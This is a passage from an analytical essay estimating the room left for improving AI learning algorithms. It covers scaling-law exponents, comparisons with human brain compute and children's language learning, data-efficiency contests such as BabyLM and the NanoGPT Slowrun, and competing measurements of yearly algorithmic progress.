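The original exponents give γ = 0.155. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 has the same effect as ten times the compute, so it multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.155, or 0.70. It therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and Chinchilla's total would fall only from 1.92 to 1.85. We can also run the calculation the other way and ask how large a gain it would take to remove more:

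| Reducible loss removed | Gain needed, original fit | Gain needed, re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 7 |
| 50% | 88 | 49 |
| 90% | 2.9 million | 410,000 |

So a learning algorithm could become a hundred times more compute-efficient and still leave almost half of an already small reducible loss. Such an algorithm may not exist, but a loss close to the irreducible minimum is no evidence against it.

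The last row should not be taken literally, because a factor of millions is far outside the range of the experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local descriptions whose slope can change from one range to another. Some papers report much smaller exponents, about 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) explains that these exponents describe the total loss, including the part that never falls, so they do not belong in this calculation.

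Small differences in loss can still greatly affect what a model can do. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. The formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.03 to 0.05 lower, depending on the fit. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, with a score of 67.5%.

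A small drop in loss can reflect a large gain in ability because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard question, and a better model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, where the old model gave it 10%. The loss on that token falls by ln 9, about 2.2, but the average falls by only about 0.002. The average could fall just as much if the model got slightly better at predicting commas, so a developer cannot work out the gain in ability from the loss alone.

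### What determines the exponents

If the data determine the exponents, a better algorithm can lower the curve but cannot make it steeper. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, give a geometric argument that they do. A photograph of a teapot may have a million pixels, but if only the angle, distance and lighting vary, three numbers describe it. Such photographs lie on a surface of dimension *d* = 3 inside a much larger space. Training examples divide the surface into small regions, and the error depends on how wide those regions are. Halving their width takes 2^*d* times as many examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/*d*.

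They tested this with data generated by one neural network, which let them choose *d*, and trained other networks to imitate it. The measured exponents were close to 4/*d*. With an exponent of exactly 4/*d*, ten times the data would remove 68% of the reducible loss at *d* = 8 but only 21% at *d* = 40. The relationship was less clear on real image datasets, although adding noise to the images strongly affected the exponent.

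Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how much uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more context. From these two measurements, they predict how loss falls as training data increases, with no adjustable constants. The predictions match the loss of small models they trained on two collections of text.

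Learning algorithms could still improve a lot with a fixed exponent. If a new method halves the reducible loss at every level of compute and γ stays at 0.155, its compute-equivalent gain is 2^(1/0.155), or about 88, at every scale. With a steeper curve, the gain would grow with compute. For example, if two methods perform equally at 10²¹ FLOP, but one has an exponent of 0.17 and the other 0.155, the steeper one has a gain of about 2.3 at 10²⁵ FLOP and about 5 at 10²⁹.

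Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, also think the exponents are fixed, but that they depend little on the details of the data. They attribute the exponents to general features of current models, such as softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Their theory gives γ = 1/6, which lies between the two Chinchilla fits. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found scaling laws in models that learned to predict random walks on artificial networks of points, which supports the idea that the data need no special structure. Liu and Gore's theory would allow a different kind of model to have different exponents, but they expect near-term progress to come from better coefficients. They present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

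Evidence is mixed on whether a better optimiser changes the exponent of a scaling law or only its coefficient. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a 40% gain in compute efficiency from Muon, a recent optimiser, over the standard AdamW. The gain was the same at every scale tested, as would be expected if Muon changed only the coefficient. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) compared seven optimisers in a simplified model of a network's last layer and found the same exponent for data once each was well tuned. But in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) measured an exponent for model size of 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with a more elaborate method. Their experiments also used a simplified model, so it is unclear whether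 the difference would hold in large language models.

Changing the architecture may have made the curve steeper at least once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found different exponents for the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced.

Even if the data determine the exponent, developers choose the data, so the data recipe is part of the learning algorithm. Bahri and colleagues' noise experiment suggests that changing the inputs can change the exponent. Their theorems also show only that a sufficiently smooth model's loss will not exceed a certain limit. Unlike the proven minimum for sorting, they do not rule out a better method.

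### Ceilings on a given chip

Kernels have much firmer limits. A kernel running at 50% of a chip's peak speed can at most double in speed, and the whole training run usually speeds up by less. If that kernel takes 30% of the running time, doubling its speed would shorten the run by 15%.

Many kernels can't get near the chip's peak speed because they spend most of their time moving numbers. To add two lists, a chip has to fetch two numbers and store one for every addition. A chip might be able to do 1,000 trillion operations per second but move only 4 trillion bytes per second. With two-byte numbers, each addition moves six bytes, so the chip can do at most 0.67 trillion additions per second, less than 0.1% of its peak. A kernel running at that rate may already be as fast as possible on its own, but an engineer could still avoid some of the data movement by merging the kernel with the operation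 before or after it.

These ceilings apply to a fixed set of operations, and a better algorithm may need fewer. Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. The standard method takes about 2*n*³ operations to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. Hutter notes that some known methods take a constant times *n*^2.81, but he judged the constant too large for these methods to help at practical sizes. Nobody knows whether a method exists that needs only about *n*² log *n* operations. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, such a method would use about 1,500 times fewer operations than the standard one if its constant were 1, but would save nothing if its constant were 1,500.

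## Human learning as a yardstick

No theorem gives the minimum compute that learning requires, but human learning can serve as a comparison. A person can become a competent researcher in about thirty years, after reading a tiny fraction as much text as a language model is trained on. The human brain is therefore a physical system that learns far more from each document than current models do, and it may also learn more from each FLOP.

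Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, used this comparison in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) to estimate how far AI software could improve. Its estimate was about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of a trillion. Forethought published the work as a rough research note and was less confident than usual in its methods.

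### Where the 12 orders of magnitude come from

The estimate has four parts:

- Human learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. This assumes that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds.
- A future model takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. (It made this assumption in March 2025, before there was a real GPT-6.)
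- A FLOP is as useful in that model as in a brain. Human learning is then 10⁵ times more efficient than the model's training, a gap of 5 orders.
- Better data, and algorithms better than the brain's, add another 4 to 10 orders.

The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12.

Of these figures, only the brain's speed comes from a detailed study. The 10²⁹ FLOP figure is a projection, about 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that chip production could allow a training run of that size by 2030, but developers might not choose to do one. Training compute doesn't always rise from one version to the next. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

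Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assumed 10²⁸ FLOP for the first system that could fully automate AI research. Published estimates for real models are lower still, and one of the highest is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. This table shows the gap between model and person, in orders of magnitude, for different assumptions about each:

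| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Model at 10²⁹ FLOP | Model at 10²⁸ FLOP | Model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 7 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | −1 | −2 | −3.3 |

With the brain held at 10¹⁵, changing only the model moves the midpoint of the estimate from 12 to 11 or 9.7. The gap therefore depends on developers' budgets as well as their algorithms. If a laboratory spent ten times as much on the same method, and we still assumed that a FLOP was as useful in the model as in a brain, the estimated gap would grow by an order of magnitude.

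The Grok 4 column is also based on the assumption that the model already matches a person. If it doesn't, current methods would need more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match one, and the gap would be larger than 2.7 orders of magnitude.

The rows of the table come from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities, scaled up from artificial systems that do the work of the retina or visual cortex, and used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

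In that last case, human learning would take more compute than any of the three models, so the comparison would give no reason to expect more efficient algorithms. But Carlsmith estimated how much compute would be enough to do the brain's work, and the minimum could be much lower. If it is, there would be more room for improvement than the table suggests.

### Improvements on the brain

The other 4 to 10 orders come from Davidson and Houlden, who acknowledge that they involve a good deal of guesswork. They list seven ways in which learning could be more efficient than a person's:

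| Possible improvement | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a network as large as the brain | 10–100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10 |
| Higher-quality material | 3–300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100 |
| Combining the genetic advantages of different people | 3–10 |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3–30 |
| Copies that exchange information directly, without language | 3–10 |

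The seven low figures multiply to about 7,300 and the high ones to about 9 × 10¹³, a range of roughly 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 orders of magnitude because some of the factors may count the same gain twice. The low estimate may also double-count gains. Six of the seven factors have a low figure of 3, and if those six improvements brought no gain, the low estimate would fall from a factor of 7,300 to a factor of 10.

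The largest factor depends on the claim that the brain has too little data for its size. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, which Davidson and Houlden treat as parameters. They count one data point per second, or 10⁹ in 30 years. The Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would call for 2 × 10¹⁵ data points, two million times as many. They extrapolate from the Chinchilla results that a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

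The formula's original constants also give about 4.5 orders of magnitude. But the network that supposedly matches the brain would then have only about 350 million parameters and learn from about 8 billion tokens. The largest GPT-2 was more than four times that size and performed far below a human expert, so a formula fitted to language models evidently does not describe brains. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may scale quite differently, which is why their range for this factor is so wide.

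They also interpret the 4 to 10 orders as increases in ability at a fixed amount of training compute. The savings in compute at a fixed level of ability may be much smaller. If all 12 orders were savings in compute, a developer could train Forethought's future model with 10¹⁷ FLOP. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would finish that training in under two minutes, which is hardly credible.

After allowing for uncertainty about the brain and the future AI model, Davidson and Houlden put their own total at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Their model of self-improvement uses this total as the ceiling, the point at which returns to research fall to zero. They concede that gains of this size would be far larger than any researchers have measured.

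### Counting words

The gap in data is easier to establish. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need three or four orders of magnitude more. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is 10,000 times the child's 100 million. The first generation of Apertus used 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is 110,000 times as many. Like the gap in compute, this gap grows when developers train on more data, even if the algorithm stays the same.

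Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model needed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 6 × 10¹¹ per word. The total is only six times the estimate for a human lifetime. In ten years a brain would do about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3 × 10¹⁵ for each of a child's 100 million words, about 5,000 times as much as Apertus used. Most of that computation goes into seeing, moving and everything else a child does, but having so much computation per word may partly explain why people can learn from so little text.

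### Evolution, the senses and breadth of knowledge

A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, not with random weights, so counting only thirty years of learning may leave out most of what it took to produce an adult's abilities. But the human genome limits how much evolution could pass on. It holds about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, far too little to specify the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses. It could hold an excellent learning rule and some useful predispositions, and a developer who had their equivalent could reuse them in every new model. Evolution's contribution is therefore a weak objection to the claim that better algorithms exist, but a stronger reason to doubt that anyone can find them easily, because evolution needed an enormous number of trials.

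Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. If the eyes supply a million useful bits per second, a child takes in about 26 terabytes over ten years of waking life, the same order of magnitude as the roughly 60 terabytes of text in 15 trillion tokens. Much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak, so vision alone probably doesn't explain why models need so many more words than people. But counting sensory data does weaken Davidson and Houlden's largest factor. If the brain received a million data points per second instead of one, it would have 10 per synapse, close to the Chinchilla ratio, and would no longer be short of data.

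Treating one model as equivalent to one person is also a problem, because a language model knows far more facts than anybody, across medicine, law, programming and dozens of languages. If it did the work of 1,000 specialists, we might compare it with 1,000 lifetimes of learning, or 10²⁷ FLOP. The gap to a model at 10²⁸ FLOP would then be one order of magnitude instead of four. This overcorrects, because it counts learning to read and reason 1,000 times, when the model learns these things once. A laboratory that wants an AI researcher may also have little use for the other 999 specialists. But it is hard to know how much of the training the laboratory could leave out, since general knowledge may help with research in ways that nobody has measured.

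### Training on a child's supply of text

Experiments with a fixed amount of text avoid some of these difficulties, because they compare one learning algorithm with another. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to either 100 million or 10 million words of training text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest rules. Entrants may choose their own text and architecture and use any number of FLOP. But a ranked model in the 100-million-word track may be trained on at most a billion words, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the text.

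The organisers introduced this limit in 2025 because entries that used more compute had tended to do better in 2024, and because no child hears every sentence hundreds of times. Entrants may distil a larger model into their own only if they count the words the larger model learned from.

Many of the tests show the model two pieces of text and check whether it gives the right one a higher probability. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track, a model that learned by filling in hidden words. Its developers changed which words they hid as training went on. Other strong entries combined filling in hidden words with next-word prediction. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), which drew 18 teams, the two highest-ranked systems were also encoders, the type of network that usually learns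 by filling in words. When text is scarce, next-word prediction alone may not be the best training task.

Attempts to give models a more childlike experience have done less well. According to Gul and colleagues, no entry in the image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the text-only entries. Few teams tried either approach, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a child sees, so these results do not settle the question about the senses.

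BabyLM shows that a model can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. It provides much less evidence about the abilities that make language models useful for research. Gul and colleagues report that models of this size rarely learn to pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, which larger models do routinely.

### Trading compute for data

BabyLM limits how many times a model can train on the same text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) removed that limit and asked how well a developer could do with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They expect this situation to become more common, since compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only 3%.

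They began with the standard method of repeating the text and enlarging the network. Beyond a certain point, both made predictions on new text worse, because the models overfitted, learning quirks of the training text that do not carry over to other text. The best loss was 3.75. They then made two changes:

- They increased weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update and discourages overfitting. The largest models did best at about 30 times the usual value of 0.1, which developers often copy from earlier recipes without testing it. With this change, larger networks kept improving, towards a predicted limit of 3.43.
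- They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, a technique known as ensembling. Together with the higher weight decay, it lowered the predicted limit to 3.17.

The standard method would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure assumes an ensemble of infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched the standard method with 3.75 times as much text.

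Training the ensemble took a great deal of compute, about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each of the five models made 16 passes through the text, as the team's rule of thumb implies. A developer who followed the Chinchilla ratio would train a 10-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about 10,000 times less.

Running the resulting model need not take much compute, though. The team used an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models to generate text, then trained one model of that size on a mix of real and generated text. This single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

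Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves predict about the same saving at any scale. With unlimited text, all the methods would approach a similar irreducible loss, so the advantage of the better methods is that they need less text to get there. But Apertus used about 9,000 times as many tokens as the largest test, so the prediction is uncertain at that scale.

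The largest improvement in data efficiency that Kim and colleagues report, 17.5-fold, comes from further training a finished 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for a single model that used 73 billion. Some of the improvement reflects better settings. A smaller batch size alone raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not get that change.

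In 2026 an open contest, the NanoGPT Slowrun, pushed the same idea further. Programmers already competed in "speedruns" to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Slowrun instead fixes the text at 100 million tokens and, in its least restricted form, lets contestants use as much compute as they like. The starting method took about 47 minutes on eight chips and reached a loss of 3.402. By 7 March, a 16-hour run had lowered the loss to 3.126 with an ensemble in which each model learned partly by imitating the one before it. In an online discussion of *NanoGPT Slowrun*, the organisers said they had adopted ensembling and heavy regularisation, including high weight decay, from Kim and colleagues.

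Less than two weeks later, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched what a standard method would achieve with a billion tokens. The organisers measured this themselves, and part of the gain may disappear on other text because contestants keep whatever lowers the loss on one validation text.

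Even so, a tenfold gain within weeks suggests that the usual training recipe was far from optimal in its use of data. The gain closes one of the roughly five orders of magnitude between Apertus and a child. It is not evidence of a similar gain in compute efficiency, since the ensemble had 3,600 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla ratio gives for 100 million tokens.

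## Historical measurements of algorithmic progress

The comparison with people gives a rough idea of how much further learning algorithms might improve. Researchers have also measured how much these algorithms have already improved. Most of this work is observational, meaning that researchers use published facts about other people's models to infer how quickly the compute requirement fell.

### Fixing a result and tracking its cost

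The more direct of the two usual methods has four steps:

1. Choose a test and a score.
2. Find the first model that reached the score and estimate its training compute.
3. Find each later model that reached the score with less compute than any before it.
4. Plot compute against release date, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall.

Similar studies exist for older kinds of software. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that improvements tended to be small and to form a fairly smooth curve over the years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a survey of more than 100 algorithm families, which found that 30–43% improved faster than computer hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others stagnated.

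The same paper describes an early measurement of algorithmic progress in AI, by Hernandez and Brown (2020). They rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and compared them with AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. By 2019, it took 44 times less compute to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

Measured rates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the target accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for image classification halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and every 20 days at 88%. Over a full year, the first rate would reduce the compute needed threefold and the second about 250,000-fold.

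Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the target score. An old method can reach an easy score with somewhat more compute, so newer methods seem to add little. To reach a hard score, an old method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

### Fitting a formula to many models

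The other method is to fit one formula to many models at once. This in effect averages over all the possible scores, so researchers don't have to choose one. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the fit needs a lot of good data and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied this method to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on Wikipedia articles and on another standard text collection. In the Chinchilla formula, the team replaced the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year *Y*:

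*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

*Y*₀ is a reference year, and *a* and *b* are fitted to best account for newer models having lower losses than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

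The team's central estimate was a doubling every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the total for 2012–2023 at 22,000-fold, while training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. The team estimated that the doubling time was between 5 and 14 months. Epoch AI reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

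The formula assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Versions in which the scaling exponents could change over time predicted held-out results almost as well. It is therefore unclear from the data whether newer algorithms lowered the loss curve or made it steeper.

### Estimates for recent models

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure, and most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, stop being useful within a year or two because the best models get almost everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models:

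score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* controls how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

Ho and colleagues then related ability to training compute *F*:

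*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*k* measures how much ability a developer gains from more compute with the same recipe, and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. *k* was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share their algorithms and data, and it averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly gain in ability from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

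This result rests on only 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a yearly gain of 4-fold, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, because its models improved less with compute and the formula then attributes more of the progress to better recipes. Ho and colleagues also tried other methods on much the same data:

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *k* from Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
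| *k* from Llama families, most efficient models | 9 | 3–40 |
| *k* from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| *k* from all models, most efficient models | 3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |
| Fixed ability, falling compute | 10 | 2–400 |
| Simple regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |

The estimates that take *k* from all models are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so fitting a line through all of them counts some of the gains from better recipes as gains from compute.

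*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a higher figure. It measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce a level of ability falls after one developer has reached it. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses the fixed-result method, with a separate line for each of 12 scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The yearly fall in compute ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

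A commenter suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The analysis also compares two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, was more capable and took about a tenth of the training compute. But it generates much more text before it answers, so it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

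Anson Ho, who was lead author on both Epoch papers on language models, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. Ho's best guess, covering both pretraining and post-training, was a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The same article also gives a lower estimate, 2-fold to 5-fold a year, based on a simple comparison of two models. The small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU.

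An estimate based on training contests is much lower. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examined a speedrun with a fixed target loss and a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2. The contest records every winning method, and Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP each one used. With the data and network size held fixed, the gain was about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. This figure may be too high for the methods that large developers can use, because some of the winning methods may work only for small models. But a small contest also misses any method that helps mainly in large runs.

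### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates partly measure different things. A developer that is behind can catch up by training on a better model's answers or by copying published methods, but the leading developer can't do either. MIRI's figure therefore helps estimate how soon others could reproduce today's best models. The rate at which the leading developer gets more out of its own compute is more relevant to self-improvement.

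Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a statistical objection to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose formula assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Some have better algorithms than others, and this may affect how much data they use. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes their low losses to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less, perhaps because they are already ahead, the fit overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% in the first case or 93% in the second.

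Whitfill suspects that the estimated rate of progress is too high. The fit to published models gave an exponent for data of about 0.04, but controlled experiments, where every run uses the same algorithm, give about 0.37. The team calculated the rate of progress by dividing another fitted number by the exponent for data, so an exponent nine times too small would make the exponential growth rate nine times too high. Correcting this would reduce a gain of 2.7-fold a year to about 12% a year, and the 22,000-fold total to about 3-fold.

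Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and there is reason to think it goes too far. The fit to published models left out the irreducible loss, and exponents for total loss are much smaller than exponents for reducible loss. But leaving it out should shrink both numbers in the division by a similar proportion, so the result should change little. The team did get similar doubling times when they put the irreducible loss back in. Still, Whitfill's general point applies to nearly every observational estimate, and the best remedy is experiments in which the researcher chooses the algorithm and the compute.

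Many companies also do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it or leave the model out. A single inefficiently trained model can then make progress look very fast. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. If that difference came entirely from algorithmic progress, it would imply a gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold, a year. MIRI's 30,000-fold line similarly starts with Grok 3, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute.

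*Algorithmic progress in language models* also leaves out post-training. The later estimates include some of its benefits, because they use benchmark scores from finished models, but their compute figures mostly cover pretraining. This exaggerates the gain for models whose post-training used a lot of compute. The MIRI author thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for most models in the analysis, though Grok 4 is an exception.

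Developers might also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers report in their announcements with benchmarks that they leave out. Models seemed more capable on the reported ones by about two or three months' worth of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning therefore probably doesn't explain most of the measured gains, although both kinds of benchmark may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

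### Data and distillation

Even a perfect measurement of the fall in compute needed to reach a given performance would not show that learning algorithms had improved by the same factor. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which is almost six years older. Both are Transformers, and the differences in their design seem too small to explain a million-fold gain.

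Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI summarises, thinks most of the progress came from data. Early developers used web text with little filtering. Developers now select it carefully, pay experts to write more and have models generate examples for the tasks they want a new model to do well. Surge AI, one supplier of such data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue.

Distillation can produce especially large apparent gains. DistilBERT, distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of its training compute, which looks like a gain of more than 30-fold. But distillation does not seem to explain the results of Ho and colleagues, who found a 6-fold yearly gain when they excluded the models they knew to be distilled and a 5-fold gain when they included them. Developers often do not disclose distillation, however, so they may not have excluded every distilled model.

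Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), tried to divide up one large gain. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while Karpathy's nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes suggests this division of the roughly 600-fold saving:

- cheaper hardware, 6-fold
- better data, 8-fold
- better learning algorithms in the narrow sense, such as architecture and optimiser, 5-fold
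- better use of the chips, 2.5-fold

Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, guessed these numbers so that they would multiply to the known total. But the example shows how a saving of several hundredfold could include only a small improvement in the learning algorithm itself.

Gundlach's figures are broadly similar. Changes in data multiply the speedrun's 30-fold gain by about 10, which raises the yearly rate from 1.6-fold to about 2.2-fold. Gundlach doubts that better text accounts for most of that factor, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times (at least 12, by most accounts), and fresh text would have improved the model more per FLOP. Gundlach estimates that text quality alone contributed only 2-fold to 4-fold. The test behind these data figures, HellaSwag, may also favour models trained on educational web pages.

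An AI system could improve the data recipe too, so all this matters less for self-improvement than it may seem. What the system would need depends on the source of the gain. It can filter text or write practice problems using only compute, but it cannot replace paid experts until it knows what they know. To repeat a gain that came from distillation, it would need a better model to learn from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress came from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. If so, the system would also need more compute to get similar gains.

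### What past gains imply about today's algorithms

If a method from 2019 reached AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute, then AlexNet's method was at least 44 times less efficient than the best possible one. Past progress therefore shows that earlier algorithms were far from optimal, but not how far from optimal today's are. The same history is consistent with a best possible method that needs half as much compute as the current one, or a millionth as much.

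Fast progress can also slow down. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that software for linear programming, a common type of optimisation problem, became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. That is about 2.7-fold a year, the same as the paper's estimate for language models. A separate comparison of solvers from around 2001 and 2020 found an algorithmic gain of only 9-fold, or about 12% a year. The two studies used different problems, and progress was faster on a harder variant, at 50-fold. Still, extending the early trend would have overestimated later progress by many orders of magnitude.

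Language models show no clear sign of a similar slowdown. Ho and colleagues found that the ability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But this includes the effects of more compute and of models that reason at length before they answer, and the same statistical test wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Because estimates of yearly progress differ by a factor of ten, a slowdown in algorithmic progress alone could easily go unnoticed for a year or two.

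Byrnes thinks the history supports the view that current algorithms are close to the best available. On this view, developers soon approach the highest efficiency their data and hardware allow, apart from rare changes of approach such as the Transformer. Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a 10-fold gain, or around 30% a year.

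But progress would probably also be slow if large improvements existed and were hard to find. Developers had the balance between model size and training data wrong until 2022, partly because the mistake was expensive to detect. Kim and colleagues found that the usual weight decay was also wrong, about 30 times too low when text is scarce. Both mistakes could be corrected without a new theory, by running experiments that nobody had yet paid for or thought of.

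## Experiments that trace past gains to particular innovations

Published models differ in too many ways for researchers to tell how much compute each change saved. Researchers can isolate the effect of one change by training two models that differ only in that respect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports such experiments for many of the innovations that language models adopted between 2012 and 2023, the period for which estimates based on published models had suggested a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

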